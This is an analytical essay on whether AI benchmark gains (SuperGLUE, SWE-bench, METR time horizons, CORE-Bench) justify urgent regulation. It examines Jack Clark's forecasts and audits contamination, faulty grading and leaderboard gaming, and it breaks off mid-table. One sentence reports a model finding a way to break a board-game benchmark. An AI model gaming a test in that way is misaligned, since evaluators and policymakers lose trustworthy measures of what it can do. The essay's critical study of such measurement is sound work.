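# Using AI benchmark progress and saturation as evidence that policy is urgent

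## Why benchmark scores are used to argue about AI policy

People often cite benchmark scores when they debate how soon governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Some people who advise governments see how quickly AI systems approach the maximum score on new benchmarks and conclude that policy is needed sooner. The best-known examples of this argument are in *Import AI*, a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

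### How a benchmark works

SuperGLUE, for example, tests English comprehension, in part by having a system read a short passage and answer a yes-or-no question about it. Suppose there are 200 such questions. A program checks the answers against a key, and a system that gets 160 right scores 80%. Guessing would earn about 50%, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. For comparison, researchers put the same questions to a stated group of people, whose average score, say 90%, is called the human baseline. Hurried volunteers and careful specialists produce different baselines, so a headline about a model "beating humans" means that it outscored a particular group on those questions.

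A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that it can no longer distinguish between them. On 200 questions, a model at 98% and a model at 98.5% differ by one answer. SuperGLUE was created because language models had outgrown its predecessor, GLUE. By the time of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, systems had reached human level on SuperGLUE too. The report also describes scores flattening on some of the largest image-recognition benchmarks and interprets this as a sign that the field needed harder tests. Flat scores can therefore mean that a benchmark has become too easy to measure further progress, even while the technology is still improving.

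In an interview for Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Clark explained the value of common tests by asking readers to imagine carmakers who had never agreed on horsepower, so that one advertised its engines in "foxpower" and another in "flypower". He thought AI was in roughly that state. He also warned that any single score is likely to be wrong in some way, since a face-recognition system can do well on average and still fail badly on one group of people.

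### Import AI

Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026), a Chinese profile of Clark, reports that he spent his years as a Bloomberg journalist printing out AI papers and charting their results, and saw similar exponential curves in one subfield after another. In August 2016 he left Bloomberg for OpenAI, which was less than a year old. He later became OpenAI's policy director and co-founded Anthropic, according to *About*, the biography on his website, which gives his aim as making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. Since March 2026 he has led the research institute that Anthropic set up to report on the effects of its systems. Schwarzman Centre's *Unfinished Revolutions*, an Oxford events programme, puts the weekly readership of his newsletter, *Import AI*, at more than 100,000.

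Each item in the newsletter presents one piece of research, gives the result and the numbers behind it, and closes with a passage on its consequences headed "Why this matters". In February 2026, *Import AI 446* covered LABBench2, a benchmark of 1,900 tasks that tests how well AI systems can support biological research. Models searched patents and trial papers fairly well, but they struggled with scientific figures and tables, and none was very good at cross-referencing several biological databases. Under "Why this matters", Clark wrote that benchmarks of this kind will help show when AI can move from manipulating bits to manipulating atoms, and predicted that economic and scientific activity will grow vastly after that. The tasks in LABBench2 are themselves desk work, such as reading papers, troubleshooting protocols and planning experiments.

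Another item in the same issue goes further beyond its evidence. A researcher at King's College London had three language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another, and in 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. A few lines later, Clark closes by describing a world in a few years where companies and countries consult AI advisers on their major decisions. The simulation is evidence about how those models behave in a war game, but not about whether ministries will take advice from them.

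Clark also has a stake in the answer. Huxiu puts his fortune at $15.5 billion, and a reputation for powerful models is good for Anthropic's business. But the rules he asks for would bind his own company. In a lecture during the October 2026 annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, he told economists and policymakers that the "singularity" had arrived, and he called for stricter regulation and, if necessary, slower development. Readers who distrust him can at least check the numbers, because each item in *Import AI* cites the original research at the end.

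### The AI Index

The AI Index covers much more than benchmarks. Its first edition tracked at least 18 measures, including published papers, course enrolments and startups, alongside technical tests of speech recognition and computer vision. The Index began in 2017 within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term Stanford project endowed by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife, Mary Horvitz. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, conceived the Index and recruited its first steering committee, which included Clark, then at OpenAI. Shoham complained that people discussing AI were "flying blind". Stanford News' announcement, *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, likened the Index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao helped fund it.

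The AI Index lists policymakers first among its intended readers, ahead of researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. They seem to read it, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2023* (2023) mentions references to it by senior policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

Clark's role in the Index has changed over time, and accounts of it are often out of date. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* lists him as a founding member in 2017, co-chair from 2019 to 2024, and now emeritus. He and Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, signed the opening letter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California had replaced him by the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Gil and Perrault also chaired the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report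 2026*, which still lists Clark as an ordinary committee member. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce Research, has since joined Gil as co-chair. Citing Clark and the Index as two separate sources is therefore easier to justify for the recent editions than for those he chaired.

The AI Index's tone has also changed. In 2024 Perrault and Clark reported GPT-4's benchmark results and, a paragraph later, record numbers of AI regulations in the United States and record mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide, but they did not explicitly connect the two. But in that edition's technical chapter, Stanford HAI reported that closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) outperformed open ones by a median of 24.2% on ten selected benchmarks, and noted that such differences bear on policy debates. By 2026 the connection between AI progress and policy was the theme of the whole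 volume. Gil and Perrault write that the field is "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt", and Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, HAI's summary for general readers, writes that AI's capabilities are advancing quickly while the ability to measure and manage them lags.

### The case for measurement

Both publications rest on a more modest argument about information. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark, states it most fully. In their account, companies deploy AI systems in largely unregulated markets, and governments find out late. Face recognition, deepfakes and recommendation systems that radicalise their users had all caught governments off guard, although the underlying techniques had been in open research for more than a decade. Governments use inflation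 figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they mostly convened experts when an issue arose, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard.

Their remedy was for governments to build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI. They use "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and "monitoring" to mean repeating the measurement to detect changes. Benchmarks are one source of this information among several. If officials had followed ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, they could have seen commercial face recognition coming and paid for audits before companies deployed it. Monitoring could also reveal imbalances, such as AI for attacking computer systems advancing faster than AI for defending them.

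Whittlestone and Clark suggested eight pilot projects to start with:

- surveying AI datasets to see whom they leave out, and funding new ones to fill the gaps
- analysing publications to learn where a country is strong or weak
- hosting competitions that measure progress in areas of policy interest, such as industrial robots or the weaknesses of vision systems
- funding better assessment methods in commercially important areas
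- tracking the use of AI for economically relevant tasks
- recording cases of harm at national level
- monitoring adoption of AI, or spending on it, sector by sector
- monitoring who controls the talent, computing power and data that AI development needs

Only the competitions and the work on assessment methods concern tests of what AI systems can do. The rest of the list is about research activity, use, harm and resources, so a government that watched only benchmark scores would be carrying out a small part of the proposal. According to the proposal, the plan could fail if a government set up a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions, because its findings would then change nothing. The proposal also predicts that if governments did nothing, policymakers would be caught by surprise and legislate in a hurry, and private companies would pay for measurement that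 suited their commercial interests.

Clark and his company, Anthropic, continued to make this argument in 2023. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) called measurement a prerequisite for effective regulation and asked for a $15 million increase in AI funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Clark's handbook chapter, *Information Markets and AI Development* (2023), repeated that good governance depends on good information. One of its headings reads "Our benchmarks are becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate". This is a difficulty for the programme, because the measurement tools he recommends to governments become outdated faster as AI progress speeds up.

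The current version of the argument comes from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, which Clark summarised and endorsed in *Import AI 446*. Steinhardt looks at how technology has helped governments act in other fields, either by making good behaviour cheaper or by making a problem measurable. He argues that measurement makes problems visible, which makes accountability and regulation feasible. His examples of measurement serve three functions.

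| Function of the measurement | Examples from other fields | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orient strategy | Monitoring of CO₂ and temperature; COVID-19 testing | METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's trend reports (exist) |
| Shift incentives | Satellite images of methane leaks | Public benchmarks for deception, flattery of users and similar behaviour (needed) |
| Enable governance | Standard fuel-efficiency tests for cars; continuous emissions monitoring | Accounting for computing power; evaluation standards (needed) |

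A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR, an independent evaluator, had found that time horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 on. Clark agrees that METR's graph, and ImageNet before it, helped people grasp the pace of progress. Both belong in the table's top row. A government can use them to see roughly how fast AI is advancing, whereas a regulator can use a fuel-efficiency test to set a numerical standard and catch those who break it. Steinhardt marks comparable AI tests as still to be built.

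The comparisons with CO₂ and COVID-19 are also less exact than they seem. A COVID-19 test detects the infection that governments want to stop. CO₂ causes harm indirectly, but physicists know how it warms the planet. Steinhardt concedes that for AI the right thing to measure is "less obvious". There is no comparable causal account linking benchmark scores to harm, so anyone who bases policy on a score has to explain how the two are connected.

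### The argument for urgency

The case for measurement would hold even if AI progressed slowly. The case for urgency needs more. Neither Clark nor the Index's chairs set it out as a formal argument, but it rests on four premises:

1. Scores on benchmarks rise quickly.
2. The scores track abilities that matter outside the test.
3. Those abilities bring risks or benefits that need rules.
4. Rules take longer to make than the abilities take to arrive.

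If all of this is true, a government that waits for an AI ability to appear before it starts drafting policy will be late, so it ought to start now.

Benchmarks alone can show that scores are rising quickly, provided that testers run old and new models on the same questions under comparable conditions. The speed at which a benchmark saturates is weaker evidence than the scores themselves, because it depends partly on the test's difficulty, and an easy test saturates quickly even when models improve slowly.

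Whether the scores track abilities that matter is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers have in mind. More scores of the same kind cannot answer that question. When the Index launched, Shoham pointed out that computers had beaten people at Go but still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. The evidence has to come from places where people use the systems, and it can be limited. The 2026 Index cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, only 5% of which used real clinical data.

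To show that an AI ability needs rules, an advocate has to present records of harm, an analysis of who could misuse the system and how, and a judgement about which harms justify the effort of preventing them. Sometimes a test provides much of this by itself. In 2018 the Gender Shades project, which Whittlestone and Clark describe, found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and NIST later tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems for such disparities. Those scores directly measured the unfairness at issue, whereas a high score for reading comprehension does not bear so directly on any rule.

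The claim that rules develop more slowly than AI compares two speeds, and benchmarks measure at most one of them. Whittlestone and Clark assert that governance cannot keep pace with technology, citing David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, but they do not measure either speed. For a rough comparison, the European Union's AI Act was a new proposal when they wrote in 2021, and its first prohibitions took effect in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that models went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming. This fits the claim, but it covers only one law and one benchmark. Political opposition can also delay rules, apart from the time needed to draft them. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Clark said in October 2026 that President Donald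 Trump was against the idea of regulating AI and that China was not. Where a government objects to the rules themselves, faster benchmark progress will lead to earlier regulation only if it changes the government's position.

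## Building the case from benchmark gains

An advocate who wants to turn benchmark scores into an argument about policy can work through five steps:

1. Choose benchmarks close to the ability that matters for the policy. Someone who worries that AI will speed up AI research should look at tests of programming and running experiments rather than reading comprehension.
2. Record the best score at each benchmark's launch and the best score now, with both dates. Note any change in the test or in the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.
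3. Add a human baseline, and say who the people were and how much time they had.
4. Check whether the same trend appears on other benchmarks, preferably from different makers.
5. State a forecast with a date and a probability, so that readers can later see whether it came true.

The AI Index mostly collects and compares scores. Clark goes on to make a forecast.

### The AI Index's common scale

Raw scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly, because 80% may be poor on an easy test and superb on a hard one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* therefore divides each year's best score by the human baseline on the same test, so 100% means that the best model matched the humans. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy reached 93% in 2025, which is about 115% of the 81.2% that expert validators scored.

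AI models matched or passed people on ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They have since reached or approached human performance in competition mathematics and in questions that combine text with images. On OSWorld, where AI agents carry out tasks on a real computer, accuracy rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of the human score. Stanford HAI concludes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

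The height of each line also depends on how well people did on the test. A perfect score on GPQA Diamond would be plotted at 123%, but a perfect score on a test where people score 95% would be plotted at only 105%. Time limits can also lower the human score. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, human experts scored 53.7% with a 15-minute limit.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how capable models look. None of the chart's eleven benchmarks tests whether a model can read an analogue clock. On ClockBench, which does, the best model scored 50.6% in March 2026 against about 90% for people, so a ClockBench line on the chart would end at roughly 56% of the human score. Robots completed only 12% of real household tasks.

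Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to "close to 100%" in a year. This agrees with the raw scores later in the same chapter only if "close to 100%" is a share of the human baseline, like everything else on the chart. The best raw score, as of February 2026, is 76.8%, and several other models score between 70% and 76%, all running in the same scaffold. Because the test consists of real software problems that human reviewers have checked, readers could easily take "close to 100%" to mean that AI now fixes nearly all of them.

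Stanford HAI does not give the human baseline next to the chart, so this example assumes it is 80%. A raw score of 48% would then be 60% of the baseline, and a raw score of 76.8% would be 96% of it. The raw gain would be about 29 points instead of 40. The sentence omits the words "of the human baseline", so a journalist who quotes it without the chart will overstate the result. The safest way to cite the result is to give the raw score too.

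### Clark's evidence on AI research

In *Automating AI Research* (*Import AI* 455, May 2026), Clark used benchmarks to support the claim that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors. He chose tests that resemble parts of an AI developer's job.

| Benchmark | Task | Earlier best | Later best | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real software problems | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) | None given |
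| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) | None given |
| MLE-Bench | Build systems for 75 machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) | None given |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small language models by further training | None given | 25–28% (April 2026) | 51% |
| Anthropic's training-speed task | Make a small model's training code run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) | 4 times faster, after 4 to 8 hours' work |

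CORE-Bench was hard for AI systems at first, but 15 months later one of its creators declared it solved. Scores on MLE-Bench rose almost as steeply, although the best system in 2026 used a different scaffold as well as a newer model, so the model may not account for the whole gain.

PostTrainBench is the closest of the five to the ability Clark is forecasting, since it tests how well an AI system can train another one. Its demanding human baseline consists of versions of the same small models that professional researchers tuned for release. The best AI systems got about half the human score, and they did best on the parts of the job least like building a successor.

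Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws of its own and says that what matters to him is the "aggregate trend" across them.

### METR's time horizon

Clark also relies on METR's time-horizon graph. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost it constantly, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collected 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled people to do many of them against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, which METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, writes as

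$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where *t* is the task's length in human time and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has an even chance of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Clark blurs this distinction when he describes the trend as a rise in how long AI systems "can work independently". The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the rate on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows the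 code.

His series starts at 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and rises to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon grew by a factor of about 1,440, which is roughly 10.5 doublings. Counting from the middle of 2022, this took about 1,315 days, or about 125 days per doubling.

METR's own estimate of the doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. When it released its current task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Clark's numbers fit the 131-day estimate. At these three rates, a forecast that starts from a 12-hour horizon would reach about 44, 83 and 206 hours, respectively, after one year.

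The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, a forecaster at METR, explains that the test was nearly saturated. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the length of the others. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

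The trend is much less sensitive to these errors. The doubling time in Clark's series would be 141 days if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, and about 100 days if it was 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to another benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, but it puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. A policymaker can therefore rely on the growth rate more than on any claim that AI can now do tasks of a particular length.

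Even a reliable growth rate does not mean steady gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and compared that with how long the tasks take people. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the jump from 4 to 40 minutes in Clark's series falls within this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

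### From the scores to 60%

Clark gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help, and a 30% chance for 2027. He bases both estimates on a chain of reasoning whose later steps have less evidence behind them, rather than calculating them from benchmark scores.

He begins with AI engineering, which includes writing code, running experiments and making training faster. The benchmark scores best support this part of his argument, and he concludes that AI can automate much of this work, perhaps all of it. He then argues that AI mostly advances through such engineering, in which people enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. This judgement about how the field works may well be right, but none of his benchmarks measures how much progress comes from routine work and how much from new ideas.

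He is least sure about AI's creativity. In May 2026 his evidence included a project in which mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems and obtained 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. He wrote that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, and gave this as his reason for not expecting automated research in 2027. He also counts AI companies' money and declared plans as support for his forecast, though these are evidence of effort more than of ability.

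The scores also don't show that a system is reliable enough to train its successor, as the forecast requires. That training involves many tasks in a row, and a system that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time gets through all ten only 35% of the time unless it catches its own mistakes. Clark doesn't apply this arithmetic to the research itself, though he uses it later in the essay to warn that a safety technique that is 99.9% accurate would be only about 60% accurate after 500 generations of AI systems.

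Someone could accept every score in the table and still put the probability at 20% or 80%. But Clark's number is useful because he attaches a date to it and says that a miss would mean current methods have some fundamental deficiency. The forecast would be easier to judge if he had used one definition throughout. At the start of the essay he describes a system that "could plausibly" build its successor, and at the end he describes one that is able to. In 2028, the looser definition could be met when the stricter one is not.

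### Scores since May 2026

Clark's evidence from mathematics was soon out of date. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version 14 months later, in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

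Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across dozens of subjects, have followed a similar course. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported a best score of 8%. Stanford HAI recorded 38.3% for 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic announced 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, this time with tools, which may account for part of the latest gain.

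Both series strengthen the claim that new tests do not stay hard for long. They provide less evidence about automated research, because a researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking, and an exam that supplies the questions does not test this.

Forecasters have also had to raise their estimates. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that in February, and by March she expected more than 100 hours, the estimate that Clark cites. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tests Clark's forecast more directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the study's central estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate of progress.

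### Shared flaws

Clark's appeal to the aggregate trend works if the flaws in his benchmarks are independent. Suppose each of five tests has a random error of about 10 points. Averaging them cuts the error to about 4.5 points. But if all five also overstate ability by 10 points for the same reason, the average overstates it by 10 points too, and adding more tests of the same kind will not help. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) goes further, arguing that every measure of AI captures something related to capability but not identical to it, and that no measure has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement.

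A computer can check the results of Clark's benchmarks, such as whether code runs or training finishes faster. AI companies can use the same kind of check to train their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Clark notices the problem in one case. He says the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently is unusually easy to automate because its results are easy to verify. The same is true of most of his other examples.

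The best reply to the objection that benchmarks are flawed is that a constant flaw does not affect a trend. If a benchmark overstates every model's ability by 10 points, the measured difference between an old model and a new one is still correct. This reply fails if the flaw grows over time, and the flaw probably does grow, because training concentrates on the tasks that computers can check.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), supports this. It uses much longer tasks, including some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at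 scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this weakness directly affects Clark's forecast.

Figures from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work with horizons extrapolated from METR's graph using a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong objection to reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary research work, but a weaker one to the claim that AI is improving quickly, since Naam himself calls the real-world abilities impressive.

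### Clark's commercial interest

One way to test how much Clark's stake in Anthropic matters is to set aside the evidence the company produced. That removes the training-speed series and an experiment in which Anthropic's AI agents beat the company's own baseline on a safety research problem. CORE-Bench, MLE-Bench and METR's time horizons remain, and they still show an upward trend. OpenAI built MLE-Bench, and the best system on it in Clark's essay used a Google model.

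An author with a stake in the conclusion can still choose which tests to show. Clark includes unfavourable evidence, such as the PostTrainBench gap and the shortage of radical new ideas from AI, but he does not list the benchmarks he considered and left out. An academic publisher does not entirely remove the problem either, since Stanford HAI takes some of the AI Index's scores from company announcements and assumes that they are accurate.

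His interest matters most for the 60% estimate, because readers can check the scores but have to trust his final judgement. A government that wants to use the forecast could ask forecasters with no stake in an AI company to give their own probabilities based on the same table.

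## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

Before relying on a rising score, a reader should find out whether the answers were in the models' training data, whether the questions and grading are sound, and whether companies tailored their entries to the test. Checking that the first and last scores in a series come from the same test, run in the same way, also helps. Researchers have measured how much each of these problems affects scores on well-known benchmarks.

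### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination happens. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In each task, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. But the real repairs are also on GitHub, and AI companies train their models on code from GitHub, so a company can train a model on the answers without meaning to.

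According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company noticed the problem after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software project the task came from, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

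OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 knew the correct repair and had 15 turns to draw out details, while a judge model rated how much task-specific information the other models revealed. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. On one task, Google's model produced both from the task's ID alone. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

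Another check is to test models on material too new for them to have studied. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on the video game *Slay the Spire*, which is almost a decade old, and on its sequel, released in 2026. At each game's hardest setting, the model won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The two rates are not comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but a model that relied only on what it had memorized about the old game would have struggled with the new one.

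### Faulty questions and grading

OpenAI also examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, so they rejected working repairs.

That makes 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9%, the score that Clark cites, leaves only about 30 failures, so the model must have passed at least about 50 of the flawed tasks. It may have inferred the missing requirements from the project's conventions or memorized them. Clark suggests that the last 6% is noise in the test, much like the 6% of ImageNet labels that are wrong or ambiguous.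 OpenAI's audit suggests that scores become unreliable above about 84%, ten points lower than Clark's threshold, which would make the highest scores in the series the least reliable.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tasks have weak tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which raises scores.

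The most quoted figures on faulty questions come from Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, which reports "error rates up to 42%" on widely used benchmarks. The rates range from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but this does not mean that 42% of GSM8K's questions are faulty.

The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which looked for questions with odd patterns of answers. Models that do well on the whole test should be more likely than weaker models to get any one question right. If strong models miss a question that weak models get, the answer key or the grading may be at fault. Reviewers then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and the rate is the share of those 50 that they confirmed as invalid.

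Stanford HAI also seems to have misprinted the rates, probably by plotting the number of invalid questions as if it were a percentage. The rates are shares of the 50 most suspicious questions, so each should be a multiple of 2%, yet the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. Truong and colleagues give their highest rate as 84%, which is 42 out of 50. If the chart does show counts, the correct rates are 4% for MMLU Math and 84% for GSM8K.

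For GSM8K as a whole, an earlier review had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and Truong and colleagues found 16 more, for a total of about 10%. That figure depends on what counts as a fault. In a separate check of the first 100 questions, about 30 had problems, but 28 of those were grading errors. On one question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

Errors like these can badly distort a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before reviewers corrected the test and second from the top afterwards. The errors matter much less for a long-term trend, because faults in 10% of the questions cannot produce a 70-point rise in scores.

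Epoch AI began publishing benchmark reviews in October 2026. In the batch that Mantell and Stewart report, it rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and it lacked the information to judge four others. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate what share of all AI benchmarks are flawed. But an official who wants to cite a particular benchmark can now check whether Epoch has reviewed it.

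### Gaming

On Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, users type a question, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena uses these votes, rather than an answer key, to give each model a rating similar to a chess player's.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. According to Stanford HAI, just 22 points separated the four leading companies in March 2026.

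Companies can also train on what Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received about 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. Their data end in April 2025, so they wouldn't reflect any later changes in Arena's practices.

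This matters for policy because Stanford HAI uses Arena ratings to compare closed models with open ones, and American models with Chinese ones. In March 2026, the best closed model led the best open one by 49 points, so users would prefer it in about 57% of contests. If closed models still get more Arena data, part of that small lead may come from being tuned to Arena's users.

AI models can find loopholes on their own, too. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch's board-game benchmark.

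### Auditing the SWE-Bench series

The first and last scores in Clark's SWE-Bench series, about 2% and 93.9%, come from different versions of the test. The 2% score must come from the original version, because it dates from late 2023 and OpenAI did not release SWE-bench Verified until August 2024. A table in R&D World's *Anthropic claims its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview will ‘reshape cybersecurity’* shows that the 93.9% is a score on Verified.

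OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified with the same scaffold. Reviewers had discarded 68.3% of the original tasks they checked, mostly because the descriptions were too vague or the tests rejected good fixes. Verified also has a larger share of tasks with quick fixes, but scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original understated what models could do. Doubling Clark's starting score to correct for this gives about 4%, which hardly changes a rise of 92 points.

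The scaffold, which is the software around the model, could make a bigger difference. On a smaller version of the test, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. The 2023 score also came from an early scaffold, so some of the later gain came from better scaffolds.

A fairer series would use only Verified, starting with GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024. Scores would still rise by about 61 points in 20 months, although the scaffolds differ and there are doubts about the top of the scale. Clark's conclusion that AI has become much better at programming still holds, but the claim that its success rate on one fixed test rose 47-fold does not.

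### Auditing the CORE-Bench series

Clark's other steep rise is from 21.5% to 95.5% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce papers' results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a note by the benchmark's developers, gives the intermediate scores that explain the rise.

| What changed | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, in the original scaffold | 21.5% | 42% | 20.5 |
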